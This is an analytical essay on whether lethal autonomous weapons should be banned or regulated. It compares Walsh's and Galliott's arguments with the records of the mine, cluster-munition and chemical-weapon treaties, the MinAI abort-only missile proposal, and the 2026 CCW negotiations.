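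Welsh suspected in The Conversation that the exemption was a political concession. If so, it was based on which weapons governments already own, and that is a poor guide to which weapons are dangerous. It may still be sensible if it persuades governments to sign a treaty.

Galliott's example shows that the context of use matters as well as the type of machine. The naval gun is tolerable because it shoots at missiles rather than people, in a nearly empty place, for a few seconds at a time, with a crew that can stop it. A rule that mentioned only the machine would miss these conditions, but a ban can include them, and the armed quadcopter that searches for people meets hardly any of them. The law is also less specific than Galliott implies when he says that existing laws confine these guns to narrow circumstances. The general laws of war protect civilians everywhere, but no treaty keeps the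 Phalanx at sea.

### What Walsh expects a ban to do

Galliott's only evidence that UN bans are "virtually useless" is that people still lose legs to recently laid mines. This shows only that some "bad guys" disobey. A ban could still be worth having if it led armies to use the weapon less or made it harder to get.

Walsh hopes a ban would restrain regular armies through stigma and leave terrorists with nothing to buy. In The Conversation, he added that armies could still use defensive technology against any weapons terrorists built themselves. That argument again relies on the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, which Simpson had rejected.

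Walsh's best example is the blinding laser. He points out that no arms manufacturer sells one, and that none was in use in Syria or on any other battlefield in 2015. A Chinese company was offering one for sale in 1995, so sales do seem to have stopped. How much the ban contributed is less clear, because armies have other, lawful ways to kill or dazzle an enemy and may not have wanted the weapon much.

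Galliott also says that the UN has "very successfully" banned biological weapons, which is too generous. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention has no inspectors who could have caught it. Still, no army has openly used such weapons since.

Walsh makes a weaker claim about chemical weapons, that stigma has limited their use, and the evidence supports him. By 2023 the states that had declared stockpiles had destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes under international inspection. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, but inspectors later found that its air force had continued to drop sarin and chlorine. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo illustrates Walsh's argument about supply. It could not buy nerve gas, so it hired chemists and built a plant, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed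 13 people. The treaty was not yet in force, but governments already treated nerve gas as something nobody should sell.

### The mine ban under pressure

Galliott chose antipersonnel mines as his example, and their record is the best documented, though the ban on them is not strictly a UN ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an explainer on a news blog, explains that talks under the CCW had produced only modest limits because every state had to agree. In 1996 Canada's foreign minister invited governments to settle the matter outside the UN, and 122 of them signed a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

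Supply fell sharply. In 2015, Walsh counted 46 million destroyed mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, puts the total at over 55 million, from 94 countries. More than 50 countries have made these mines at some time, and the report still lists 12 as producers, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be active. But trade has begun to resume. The United States announced two shipments to Ukraine in late 2024, apparently abandoning a 1992 moratorium on exports, and Iran has advertised mines for export.

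Armed groups that cannot buy mines make them. According to Landmine Monitor, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type, while factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540. These figures count against Walsh's hope that having to develop a weapon will hold terrorists back. The difficulty of making nerve gas does hold them back, but a bomb with a pressure plate is much easier to make.

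Use and casualties fell for years and then rose. The campaign's count of people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives dropped from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2014, so the figures were close to their lowest when Galliott called the ban useless. The 2026 edition records 6,929 casualties for 2025, the most since 2020. That was 10 percent more than the year before, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British charity that clears mines. About 84 percent of the casualties were civilians.

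These totals are a poor measure of how many mines armies are laying now. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Syria's casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, largely because people were returning to land the war had left full of explosives. By contrast, in Myanmar, which had 1,891 casualties, both sides in the civil war are still laying mines. The 2026 edition found new use by the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in 12 other countries. Of those five governments, only Ukraine's belongs to the treaty. The "bad guys" are therefore mostly states that never joined the treaty and armed groups that could not sign it.

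The departure of countries that had complied with the treaty is a more serious problem. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland are the first states ever to leave it. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine has told the UN that it is suspending the treaty during the war, which the treaty does not allow. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, so the treaty now has 162 members.

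*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), attributes Finland's decision above all to what it had learned from the war in Ukraine about Russian strategy and tactics. Global Rift quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of mines gives "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". This suggests a better argument than Galliott's. A ban restrains scrupulous states, and when they feel threatened by a neighbour that never accepted it, they may decide that it is too dangerous to keep.

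Even so, the ban continues to hinder the countries that left it. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that Finland destroyed more than a million mines after joining in 2012 and now wants to buy a million new ones. It hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and expects to receive the full order only in the 2030s. Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports that Poland is consulting manufacturers about deliveries of millions of mines. The treaty still binds Finland's allies, and FOI expects cooperation with Sweden to be a particular problem because Sweden interprets its obligations strictly.

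Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, show a similar pattern. Members of the treaty against them mostly obey it, and the wars happen elsewhere. Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty in March 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists 124 member countries. *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., gives at least 1,063 casualties for 2025, against a peak of 1,172 in 2022, most of them in Ukraine. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which had signed the treaty, used the weapons in 2025.

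### Mines, lasers and software

Mines are in one way a close precedent for autonomous weapons. Nobody approves the explosion when a person steps on a mine, so some people already regard mines as crude autonomous weapons. The Ottawa treaty shows that most states will give up a useful weapon that kills without a person deciding at the time, at least while they feel safe.

But a mine or a blinding laser is a separate product, and officials can count mines and watch a state destroy them. An autonomous drone may be the same aircraft, with the same explosive, as a remotely piloted one that the letter would allow. A technician could install the software that makes it autonomous in minutes and delete it before an inspection. Armies also have a stronger reason to want autonomous drones than they had to want blinding lasers, because a drone that can finish an attack by itself keeps working when the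 enemy jams its radio link, as both sides in Ukraine constantly do.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison in this respect, since the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The 1972 convention deals with this by banning germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. States could likewise define forbidden software by its purpose. But the Soviet programme showed that outsiders can't easily tell what a laboratory is doing, and they would have the same difficulty with a drone unit.

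Walsh's remark about "a few lines of code" exaggerates the problem for advanced weapons. A few lines might send a car into a crowd, but a swarm that can find camouflaged soldiers and leave farmers alone takes data, testing and money. A ban could discourage companies from developing such a swarm and armies from buying it. It would do less to stop a crude drone that attacks any person it detects, because the drone's makers would not mind its errors and could adapt civilian software that already recognises and follows people.

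## Regulation instead of a ban

Galliott makes only two points about regulation as an alternative to a ban. He says that existing laws already limit the use of naval guns to narrow circumstances, and that regulation should be more effective. He does not propose a specific rule, say who would write or enforce it, or identify a weapon it would stop. His two points are also hard to reconcile, because laws that were already effective would not need to become more so.

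### The arms race and the rule-breakers

Walsh's main complaint in The Conversation was that Galliott never answers the letter's argument about an arms race. Walsh thought a critic of a ban should "explain clearly what endpoint they are proposing instead". He also listed supporters of a ban, among them the Red Cross, the ambassadors of Germany and Japan, and the editorial pages of the *Financial Times*. Their support does little to prove that a ban is right, but Walsh's demand for an endpoint is fair. An opponent of a ban could deny that the race will happen, argue that its outcome will be tolerable, or argue that a ban would not stop it. Galliott comes closest to the third argument when he calls UN bans useless. If he is right, the race happens with or without a ban, dictators and terrorists still end up with cheap autonomous weapons, and he has to explain what regulation would do about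 that.

Galliott would find this hard to explain, because "bad guys" who ignore bans will ignore regulations too. A warlord willing to buy a banned drone will not put a lawful one through safety tests. Regulation may even be harder to check than a ban, because finding the weapon is not enough to show a violation. An inspector must also learn where the army uses it, against what, and who supervises it. Galliott could reply that governments are more likely to keep rules that let them keep a useful weapon, and the recent departures from the mine treaty give this some support. But he doesn't make this argument in the op-ed, and it applies only to governments.

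### A missile that can refuse

In 2018, Galliott and the Australian defence scientist Jason Scholz made a concrete proposal in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, an article for a US Air Force journal. They call it minimally-just autonomy, or MinAI. MinAI can stop a weapon from attacking something that the law protects, but it does not choose what to attack.

Suppose intelligence officers identify a building as an ammunition store, and a commander orders a missile strike on it. Neither the officers nor the commander know that medics moved in the day before and painted a red cross on the roof. As the missile descends, its software recognises the cross in the camera footage. The targeting data didn't include a cross, so the missile abandons the attack and follows a failsafe instruction, such as flying into open ground. It also logs what happened for investigators to review.

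Galliott and Scholz would also program weapons with the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites, and have them recognise signs of surrender. They grant that some of these tasks are harder than others. They hope AI might prevent tragedies such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it, but their list of things to avoid would not help in that case because a train carries no protective emblem.

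Arkin, the roboticist who in 2015 called a ban premature, had designed a more ambitious system called an ethical governor. The robot's own tactical software proposes an attack, and the governor checks it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, including whether the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. With MinAI, a person has already ordered the strike, and the system only has to recognise a few things that it must not attack. Galliott and Scholz expect fewer fatal errors from MinAI than from a robot that has to work out what it may do, because MinAI has less to interpret.

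Mistakes also do less harm with MinAI. If the missile mistakes a stain for a red cross, the army wastes a missile and perhaps loses an opportunity. If it overlooks a real cross, it hits the building, as it would have done without the software. But if Arkin's governor wrongly approves an attack, the robot may kill people whom nobody had decided to attack. MinAI could still do harm indirectly, since commanders who rely on the missile to avoid protected sites may check their targets less carefully. Galliott and Scholz warn that relying on more complicated systems could weaken operators' moral judgement, but they don't apply the warning to MinAI.

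Galliott and Scholz want to introduce MinAI through the legal review of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. A 1987 commentary extends this to modified weapons, so adding MinAI to an old missile would require a fresh review. Reviewers normally examine a weapon's performance and assume that people decide how to use it, but with MinAI they would also have to test the missile's decisions. Galliott and Scholz suggest making the recognition of protected objects a recommended standard, and sharing the code and images so that poorer countries can afford MinAI and researchers can find its weaknesses. This is a real and inexpensive regulatory proposal, but each state reviews its own weapons, Article 36 does not prescribe a method, and states would not be obliged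 to follow a recommended standard.

An enemy could also exploit the safeguard by painting a red cross on a real ammunition store. The laws of war forbid this, but Galliott and Scholz accept that some fighters will do it, so they make the missile respond only to an *unexpected* symbol. If officers have noticed the cross and confirmed with the Red Cross that it is fake, they can let the attack go ahead. Officers who know about a real hospital can also let an attack on it go ahead, so MinAI can prevent mistakes but not deliberate crimes.

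Software can also make errors that a person would not. In an experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers added marks resembling wear and tear to stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a speed-limit sign. Somebody might use similar marks to prevent a missile from recognising a real red cross. Another team found that standard detectors, which first have to locate the sign in a scene, recognised the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find this reassuring but say the problem needs more research.

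### Whether a ban would cover MinAI

Galliott and Scholz present MinAI as a reason not to ban AI in weapons. They were answering a 2017 letter that asked Australia's prime minister to take a stand "against weaponizing AI". Their argument works against a ban that broad, but not against the 2015 letter, which does not cover cruise missiles for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The missile in the example goes where a person sent it and can only abort the strike.

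Later definitions give the same result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that "locking on" to a target somebody has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous. Government experts working under the CCW clarified in their draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), that a weapon can still be autonomous if a person set the parameters of its targets. So a missile that searches an area for any tank of a certain type is autonomous, but a missile aimed at a particular building is not.

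An army could install MinAI in both missiles, but it would achieve less in the one that searches for its target. That missile can choose the wrong target, and most wrong targets carry no emblem. MinAI would not have saved the three farmers whom the imaginary drone mistook for fighters, because they had no red cross and did not know they should surrender.

### The case that a ban does harm

The op-ed argues that a ban would be pointless, and hardly argues that it would make matters worse. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt (2022), in *Taming the Killer Robot*, make that stronger claim. Galliott was by then working for Australia's Department of Defence, as was Austin Wyatt, while Massimiliano Cappuccio was a philosopher at UNSW. They find four flaws in a pre-emptive ban:

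- Ethically, it would delay weapons that choose targets more selectively and hit them more accurately, and so make war crueller. Using such weapons might sometimes even be a duty, for example when a robot could save a village from invaders.
- Scientifically, it would keep researchers from gathering the data they need to make autonomous systems trustworthy, including civilian ones.
- Politically, it would be too vague to enforce, because the software in a weapon can be almost identical to civilian software and inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. States might set up "highly secretive programmes" and disguise the weapons as civilian technology. Arguing about a ban also delays agreement on useful rules.
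- As for motives, contractors who work openly for democratic armies have good reason to abandon untrustworthy weapons. Those who work secretly for militias do not, and a ban would not stop them.

The claim about secrecy has some historical support, since the Soviet Union ran its largest biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons. But armies already keep their weapons software secret, and strict regulation would give them a similar motive to hide it, because a government has as much reason to conceal a drone that would fail a safety test as one that is illegal. The complaint about vagueness applies to regulation as well as to a ban. Galliott and colleagues want international standards for designing, developing and deploying any autonomous weapon, and nobody can apply those standards without deciding which weapons are autonomous.

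Galliott and his co-authors also speculate about motives, as he did in the op-ed. In 2015 he thought the signatories really feared sentient robots. In the 2022 paper, he and his co-authors attribute to the signatories of a later letter a "real concern" that armed forces are unready or unwilling to regulate themselves. They answer that democratic countries test new weapons thoroughly before adopting them. This may be true, but the signatories of the 2015 letter were mainly worried about dictators, warlords and terrorists.

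### The 11 principles

Instead of a ban, Galliott and colleagues propose 11 principles based on the US Department of Defense's five and on technology companies' codes. Some are very general, such as being sensitive to the environment. Those on human control, certification and malfunction are more specific and closer to rules that an army could break.

Under the principle on control, everyone who builds or uses an autonomous weapon is accountable for their part, and investigators must always be able to review the decision to use it. Galliott and colleagues reply to the responsibility gap by treating unpredictable behaviour as a risk that makers and users knowingly take. But they do not insist on a human "in or on the loop", meaning someone who approves each strike or who watches and can stop it. A related principle requires only that people have "at least an indirect, asynchronous influence"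 on the weapon's decisions, so setting limits the day before a strike might be enough.

That is less than most armies already do. According to the ICRC, a human operator watches almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. The naval guns that Galliott defended in 2015 have a crew that can order them to hold fire, but his later principle would apparently allow a gun without such a crew. Some governments also prefer to interpret control loosely. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the phrase in the CCW draft on the understanding that it did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

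Galliott and colleagues compare certifying weapons with certifying civilian electronics, which inspectors must approve before sale. They would prefer a body such as the UN to impose the standards, with joint standards among allied armies as the alternative. This preference is striking because Galliott's op-ed called UN bans "virtually useless". It makes sense if he thinks states will accept tests more readily than prohibitions, but a UN standard needs the agreement of much the same governments as a UN ban.

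The principle on malfunction requires that a weapon stay safe and controllable when it does something unexpected. Galliott and colleagues cite the 2007 Oerlikon accident, in which an automatic anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise. They suggest a hard-coded way to cut off the part that fires, a remote or manual off switch, and automatic shutdown when the weapon detects a fault. These measures are sensible, but a remote switch fails if the enemy jams the radio link, and automatic shutdown does not help when the weapon is working normally but has misidentified someone.

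All this is far more specific than the op-ed, and it partly answers the objection about compliance. Armies don't want weapons that shoot their own soldiers, so they have a selfish reason to follow rules about reliability, but less reason to follow rules that only protect foreign civilians. Galliott and colleagues admit that it is often unclear who could enforce their principles, and suggest a group of independent experts. They cite the publicity when Google's AI ethics board collapsed as evidence that such groups matter. But that board had lasted little more than a week, and a government at war has less reason than a company to fear bad publicity.

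The principles do less to answer Walsh. Galliott and colleagues hope that common standards would keep two countries' autonomous weapons from setting off an unintended escalation, which is a real danger in an arms race. But the principles don't limit how many weapons a country builds or whom it sells them to. Galliott and colleagues also note that terrorist groups can already afford the cheapest and least safe models, which is close to what the letter predicted. Their approach implies that responsible armies would have certified weapons while everyone else would still have uncertified ones.

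### What governments are negotiating

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says, "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC would prohibit those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require a human supervisor who can switch them off.

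The permitted targets would be things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be full of ordinary passengers again before an autonomous weapon strikes. A warship's status doesn't change in this way, but a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or surrendering.

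This proposal works better than the letter's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. It would allow a naval gun that shoots down missiles but ban the quadcopter that hunts people, as well as any sentry gun that fires at people by itself, even for defense. It would also write into law the conditions that make Galliott's naval gun tolerable, which he had assumed were already law. He would still object to the ban on targeting people, since he and his co-authors think that doing so might sometimes be a duty. The disagreement is therefore about a narrower class of weapons than the op-ed suggests.

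Governments have been less ambitious. By the summer of 2026 the CCW experts had a draft that would prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It would also require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic conditions. The ICRC thought this was enough to start negotiating a treaty, but objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to military objects. The remaining provisions have much in common with Galliott's principles.

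In November 2026 the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with it. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be binding, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia delayed the meeting by objecting to its agenda, and the United States suggested five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026). Early on 21 November the members reached a compromise that, according to Reuters, gives governments two years to develop rules and leaves open whether these will be legally binding.

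The main obstacle in Geneva was that powerful states did not want binding rules of any kind, even though the draft would have let them keep most of their weapons. This counts against the claim that campaigners for a ban are delaying regulation, and it weakens the hope that such states will accept regulation because it restricts them less than a ban. Since all 128 members must agree, some observers want to move the talks elsewhere, as Canada did with mines. That could produce a stricter treaty, but probably without the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

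### How far autonomous targeting has spread

The letter's signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, and they were right. It is less clear whether the arms race they predicted has arrived. The ICRC says that one is under way and that the weapons are "spreading fast", but it was campaigning for a treaty at the time. In its longer legal paper, the ICRC more cautiously says that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, though they have begun to relax these limits.

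Autonomous attacks on people still seem to be uncommon. Activists told the Associated Press that armies had in a few instances used drones that strike independently but had not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously, which suggests they did not yet consider it normal. So autonomous weapons have not become the Kalashnikovs of today, although armies are developing them and no ban prevents it.

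Drones with a human operator have spread much further. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and says people remain in control of the semi-autonomous drones used there and in Ukraine and Gaza. The letter's ban would not cover a drone whose pilot chooses every target. MinAI could be used on such a drone, because Galliott and Scholz designed it for weapons that people aim. But it would protect only people its software recognises as protected, such as patients in a marked hospital, and only if the operator did not mean to hit them.
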